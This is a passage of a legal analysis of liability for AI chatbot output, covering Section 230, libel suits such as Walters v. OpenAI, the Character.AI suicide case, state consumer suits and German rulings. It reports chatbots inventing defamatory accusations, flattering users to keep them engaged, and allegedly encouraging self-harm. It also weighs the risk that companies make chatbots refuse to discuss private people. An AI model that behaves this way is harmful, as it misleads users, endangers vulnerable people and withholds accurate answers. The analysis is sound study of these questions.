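Perault argued in Lawfare in early 2023 that ChatGPT co-creates its answers and that OpenAI is therefore an information content provider. Lawfare later hosted a debate between him and Miers. Cox agreed with Perault. He told *The Washington Post* that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", and Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023) reported the same position. Ron Wyden, the law's other author, also agrees.

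These are later opinions, as with *Zeran*, but Cox's answer on chatbots follows from the test he gave the Senate in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Godwin approved of that test, which is the best reason to infer that he would deny immunity for statements a chatbot makes up.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the subject in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He observed that AI already generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Section 230 uses those verbs to describe the software whose providers it covers. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* likewise concludes that the law probably does not apply to services like ChatGPT. But Gorsuch's remark was part of a question about recommendations, and the Court resolved *Gonzalez*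 that May without ruling on Section 230. His remark also leaves open whether the law covers a chatbot's faithful summary of an article, since summarizing is more or less digesting.

Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* argues against immunity as policy. The advocacy group says immunity would make the rest of society bear the costs of a barely tested technology while technology companies collect the benefits.

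If Dana posts a lie about Lee on a forum, Lee can try to sue Dana. If a chatbot invents the lie in answer to a neutral question, Lee has no human author to sue. Treating the chatbot as a separate speaker whose words the company merely carries would not help Lee, because nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. Section 230 usually shifts responsibility from the service to the author, but Volokh wrote in 2023 that immunity for libelous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

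### How the design of the system matters

A chatbot's language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Many chatbots also search the web first and add the pages they find to the model's input. Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, note that such products work as quasi search engines, which makes it harder to distinguish finding content from creating it. A single answer can quote one page, paraphrase another and add a sentence that appears in neither.

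*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), a paper from Stanford, concludes that any analysis of Section 230 immunity depends on such technical details. It applies several legal theories to defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, and argues against blanket immunity for AI. In Lee's case, a court would ask whether the chatbot retrieved an article, whether the article contained the accusation, and whether the summary changed it. If the article said that police had cleared Lee and the summary left this out, the company's omission is very much like deleting the word "not".

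The paper also urges courts and lawmakers to consider which chatbot designs their rules would encourage. If companies are liable only for what their chatbots add to copied material, they have a reason to build chatbots that quote their sources closely. This would probably reduce made-up claims. But it could discourage a company from having its chatbot add that an accusation is disputed, since that sentence would be the company's own. Prodigy had a similar problem in 1995, when a New York court treated it as a publisher because it moderated its users' posts.

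### Which of Godwin's premises carry over

Godwin's premise about volume applies to chatbots at least as well as to social networks. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and no staff of editors could read every answer before users see it. Companies can test a model before release and filter its answers, but a filter, like a forum moderator, can't determine whether a claim such as "Lee poisoned a dog" is true.

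The bookstore model gives the maker of a chatbot a much weaker defense. Like a bookseller, the maker can say it didn't know about a particular answer, but its own product composed the words. Godwin's restaurant example also suggests a limit, since it would be odd to excuse the proprietor for a waiter's slander as well as a customer's. A chatbot that faithfully summarizes an article is closer to the bookstore, because the accusation has an author whom Lee can find and sue.

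If a chatbot's words count as its maker's own, the moderator's dilemma mostly disappears. Prodigy would have been safer from liability had it never moderated, but a chatbot's maker is exposed with or without safeguards, and good ones reduce the number of unlawful answers it could be sued over. Miers argued in 2023 that losing Section 230 could discourage companies from adding safeguards, but this seems unlikely unless courts treat a safeguard as proof that the company knew about a danger. Overblocking is a more serious risk. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss private individuals or anyone accused of a crime, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones.

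Godwin's argument about legal costs also applies to AI developers, since a small developer is no better able to pay for discovery than a small forum. But he used it to defend services against suits over other people's words. Small newspapers also struggle with legal bills, and Section 230 has never protected them from suits over what their own reporters write.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

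Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the question in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's protection. The bill defined generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Bailey (2023) objected in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* that the bill would stifle the technology.

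Mike Masnick attacked the definition in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. He pointed out that it would probably cover the automatic summaries in search results, which courts had protected, and might cover any social network that helps users polish their posts. If someone sued Google for defamation over a search summary, the company could no longer end the case with a simple motion under Section 230. It would have to argue, possibly after discovery, that software cannot know a statement is false.

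Masnick is right that the definition was too broad. He was less convincing when he asked why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 did not already protect AI companies, because Congress can pass a law to settle a doubt. He also argued that there is always a human to blame, either for writing the prompt or for publishing the answer. That isn't true when a chatbot gives a false answer to an innocent question and the reader simply believes it.

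Fortune (2025) reported that an objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill in the Senate, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Miers still opposes a blanket exclusion, even though she now thinks Section 230 largely doesn't cover chatbots. At a panel that Hiroki summarized, she warned that such an exclusion could reach ordinary ranking, sorting and editing of third-party content.

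EFF wants courts to work through the gray areas before Congress legislates. Some of the justices would prefer that Congress go first, at least on changes to existing law. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes Justice Elena Kagan asking in *Gonzalez* whether a change was "something for Congress to do, not the Court".

### Rulings through 2026

As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to the Daily Journal. The closest American decision came on March 24, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said they had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, refused to dismiss the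 case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced its text without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed a suit over similar scams. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, but Seeborg held that Section 230 covered this because only the scammers had written the ads. Eric Goldman discusses both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). He writes that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces but may still cover verbatim repetition.

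*Bouck* resembles the case in which Dana asks for a notice about Lee and the chatbot embellishes it. If a company can lose immunity for embellishing a scammer's pitch, it should have an even weaker claim to immunity when its chatbot invents an accusation with no help from the user. But Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and other judges need not follow him. On June 11 he dismissed the case because a 1998 federal law bars most class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors' claim that Meta had helped write the false statements had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense, but it also brought the case under the 1998 law.

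Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at this early stage. Other suits have gone forward on different grounds. Quinn Emanuel cites a wrongful-death case in which the chatbot company Character.AI had not invoked Section 230, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let a libel claim proceed in July on ordinary defamation precedents.

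A lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers against Elon Musk's company xAI may be a harder case for the user-as-creator theory. They allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. The suit could test the boundaries of Section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). Whoever requested the images shares the blame, but xAI's software made them.

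A Munich court has treated an AI search summary as Google's own content under German law because the summary made new statements. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. The AI had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. O'Kroley also complained that Google linked him to someone else's misconduct, but the excerpt in his case reproduced words from a single page.

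American appeals courts may take years to reach the issue. Many of the largest AI companies are in California, where a company can no longer appeal immediately after a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defense (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Trial judges like Seeborg will therefore decide the first cases, and companies that settle will never get an appellate ruling.

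## Who is liable for chatbot output without immunity

If a chatbot tells a stranger that Lee poisoned a dog, and a judge decides that Section 230 does not protect the company behind it, Lee must still prove a wrong that the law recognizes, such as libel, negligence or a defective product. Roommates.com lost its immunity in 2008 but won its case four years later, and an AI company could also win without immunity.

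### Libel when nobody chose the words

To win a libel case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant was at fault, as well as that the statement was false and damaging. A private person like Lee usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

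Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought what appears to be the first libel suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI that June. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

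One of the judge's grounds was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gets things wrong, and Riehl admitted that he hadn't believed the answer. In his brief, Walters had tried to preempt the point about warnings by comparing OpenAI to a gossip who admits that a rumor may be false before passing it on, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

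The gossip comparison is good because a person who begins that way can still be liable for what follows. Walters had difficulty because the only person known to have read the chatbot's claims about him didn't believe them. If a neighbor believes the chatbot and stops speaking to Lee, a general warning at the bottom of the screen should count for much less. The law professor Eric Goldman thought Walters's suit was terrible and therefore a poor guide to later ones. But he also wrote that "this litigation genre is moot" if disclaimers are enough to defeat libel claims (Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

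Cason also held that Walters had not shown fault. No OpenAI employee wrote the sentence about him or read it before Riehl did, so none knew it was false. OpenAI did know that ChatGPT makes things up in general, but if that were enough to prove recklessness, almost any false statement by a chatbot would meet the fault requirement.

Courts could instead look for fault in what people at the company did before release, such as how they tested the model and whether they tried to reduce its errors. Goldman writes that Cason gave OpenAI credit for following industry-standard practices. That is a generous standard while the whole industry sells chatbots that invent things, and courts have not always accepted common practice as a defense in other industries. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios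 for weather reports, even though most owners did not supply radios.

A complaint makes fault much easier to prove. Once Lee has shown the company that the story is false, someone there knows it, and repeating the story looks like negligence or even actual malice. The activist Robby Starbuck says he complained to Google well before suing it for libel, in a case that a Delaware judge allowed to proceed in July 2026. This kind of liability would resemble Godwin's bookstore model, in which sellers are liable for a book after they learn what is in it. But removing a claim from a chatbot is harder than taking a book off the shelf, because the chatbot composes each answer afresh. The company has to filter out the claim or retrain the model, and the claim may still reappear in different words.

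### Defective products and negligence

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have been reluctant to extend this rule to information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court reasoned that their complaint was about the ideas in the book.

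Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, raised the question of whether a chatbot is like that book. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. A chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had sexualized conversations with him and allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida that October, with claims including negligence and product liability. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders.

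On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly a feature of the app, but harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with a troubled user. The company produces that tendency through training, yet users encounter it only as words. Lee's claim would probably fail under this distinction, because the harm comes from the content of one sentence.

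Garcia would also have had to prove causation at trial. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes this as a case-by-case question, since many factors influence a suicide. No jury considered it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view, reached when she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

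### The states' consumer protection suits

State consumer protection laws prohibit businesses from misleading their customers. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under these laws, each in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety.

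The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. That demand goes well beyond an ordinary consumer case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack" and wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

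These claims avoid some of Garcia's difficulties. Section 230 does not cover OpenAI's assurances about safety because they are its own words. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. An attorney general seeking penalties often does not have to prove that a specific assurance caused an injury. The allegations about ChatGPT's personality are easier to challenge, since OpenAI can argue that they are really about speech.

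Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims over children's safety. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. The eight newer cases are at an early stage, and even complete success would not help Lee, who is not OpenAI's customer and did not rely on its advertising.

### Two German rulings

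German courts have more readily held businesses responsible for what their AI systems tell people. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose managing directors call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The chatbot on its website had told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought the case.

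Aesthetify argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot, using only accurate text from Aesthetify's website, and that the system answered autonomously in ways nobody could trace. The judges replied that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with customers, and that the company had enough control over it. Aesthetify had proved this itself by having the chatbot fixed after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

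The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay €260 toward the association's costs. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision, in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares. In both cases, the business that put the chatbot on its website was liable, regardless of who had built the model.

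On May 28, the Munich court granted an injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the company's own AI. Such an injunction requires no fault under German law. Google argued that users could check the links beside the overview and knew that AI answers need checking. The judges answered that people are liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as newspapers are liable for misleading headlines. They added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link (LG München I (2026)).

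This is nearly the opposite of Cason's approach to disclaimers, although the reader in her case had in fact disbelieved the answer. The Munich judges also worried about the person in Lee's position. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so a narrower rule for Google would have left a gap in their protection. Google said liability would make AI search impossible but offered no evidence.

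Four days later a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim over AI Overviews that mentioned cheaper versions of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the text of those overviews stayed close to the search results. A plaintiff in the United States could not easily do what the Munich publishers did, because libel damages there require fault and judges rarely forbid a statement before a full trial has found it false.

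### The First Amendment defense

Godwin said that Section 230 gives activists "breathing space", a phrase the Supreme Court applied to libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An advertisement in the *Times* about civil rights protests had contained several small errors, and an Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner who supervised the police. The Supreme Court overturned the award, reasoning that people make mistakes in any free debate and that critics who fear ruinous damages will hold back even true statements. It therefore required officials to prove actual malice.

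Godwin took a similar view in May 2020, writing on Techdirt that open societies need "a fairly high degree of tolerance for unintentionally false expression". A chatbot's inventions are usually unintentional, at least in the sense that nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone, but his statement isn't enough to infer that he would excuse them. *Sullivan* protects people who might otherwise be afraid to speak. A chatbot has no such fear, but its developer might, and could stop it from discussing politicians at all.

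Even then, *Sullivan* would not give the developer immunity. Newspapers have full First Amendment protection and still lose libel cases when they are at fault. Private plaintiffs like Lee have to meet an easier standard than officials do.

Companies want the First Amendment to protect them much more broadly in cases like Garcia's. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred her suit, just as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If courts accept this argument, most injury claims, including those for negligence, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence, according to an AEI article. Its author thinks the Constitution protects chatbot output.

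Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's case, welcomed the decision as a sign that companies could not escape responsibility merely because their products hold conversations. FIRE, a free-speech group, called her analysis "cursory" and offered a brief supporting an early appeal.

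A company that calls the output its own speech gains a constitutional defense, but it becomes the speaker for purposes of libel and gives up the argument that Section 230 protects it. A plaintiff can weaken the constitutional defense by arguing that the output is nobody's speech, but then has trouble explaining who committed the libel. Garcia could accept that difficulty because her case was about a product, but Lee could not.

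The better argument for protecting chatbot output is based on the rights of the people who read it. A law forbidding chatbots to criticize the president would violate readers' rights whether or not anyone counts as the speaker. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But readers' interest in receiving information is a weak reason to excuse a missing age check or to protect a false accusation against a private person.

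### Large developers, start-ups and open-weight models

Godwin's argument that legal burdens favor established platforms applies fairly directly to AI. By Goldman's count, OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in the Walters case, and he suspected that two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. OpenAI needed this much legal help to defeat a weak claim, and a start-up might have had to settle.

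Writing in Brin, Hanson and Godwin's 2024 collection of short essays, *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, Zach Weissmueller of Reason likewise warned that broad regulation imposes demands "that only multibillion dollar companies can reliably handle". He proposed combining light regulation with strict liability, so that developers could release what they liked but would have to pay for any harm it caused.

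Strict liability could make some lawsuits cheaper, because the parties would not have to search internal emails for evidence of carelessness. But developers would lose more often, and a start-up might not survive one large award or have the money to pay the victim. A negligence rule is better for careful developers, but they have to pay lawyers to prove that they were careful. If judges define care by what OpenAI and Google do, a small company may also be at fault for lacking a testing department.

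However, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce far more false accusations than one with a few thousand, so damages rise with a company's size even if the cost of defending a single case does not. The early American suits have mostly targeted OpenAI and Google, and Garcia sued Google along with a start-up.

Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download the trained model, and the developer cannot afterwards withdraw other people's copies or add a filter to them. Liability after a complaint makes little sense for a developer who cannot act on it. The Hamm court's approach would place responsibility on whoever runs the model for customers, which would spare the developer but could hurt small businesses. A clinic worried about its chatbot might prefer to buy from a large vendor that promises to cover its legal costs. Direct liability would therefore probably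 give the largest developers some advantage, but how much depends on whom the law makes responsible and for what.

### Godwin's professional code

In the May 2020 article, Godwin proposed his own remedy for the conduct of technology companies, a code of ethics under which they would owe users fiduciary duties. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers have these duties, which require them to act in the interests of people who depend on them. Companies would have to be truthful with users and not exploit their personal data to manipulate them, even if the users paid nothing. He wanted an industry-wide code because a company can change its internal rules whenever it likes. Legislators would eventually write the code into law.

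He was concerned mainly with Facebook, privacy and disinformation. His 2024 essay, in the collection by Brin and colleagues, applies the medical comparison to AI but is more tentative. He writes that physicians drew up modern codes to provide fixed points while medical knowledge kept changing. He suggests that AI practitioners begin with "First do no harm" and add values such as autonomy, privacy and equity. He leaves regulation for later and does not mention fiduciary duties.

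A fiduciary duty would suit a case like Garcia's fairly well. A company that had to put a 14-year-old's interests first could hardly design a chatbot to keep him talking at the expense of his health. The duty would help Lee less, because doctors owe their duties mainly to their patients, and Lee never used the chatbot.

Doctors have malpractice liability as well as a code. American patients were already suing their doctors when the American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, so the history of medicine gives little support to waiting for a code before deciding on legal duties. A code and liability can work together, since courts judge doctors largely by the accepted practice of their profession. An AI code could give judges a better measure of negligence than whatever the leading companies do. But if those companies wrote the code, they would be setting the standard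 for their own liability.

### Liability bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would largely settle the dispute in Garcia's case over whether a chatbot is a product. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from many suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems for clients. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own malpractice. The bill would not protect developers when an ordinary person asks a chatbot for medical advice.

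The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lee is a third party, but "actions" seems to describe an AI agent damaging somebody's computer system better than a chatbot getting a fact wrong. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

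Transformer compares it with two other proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.
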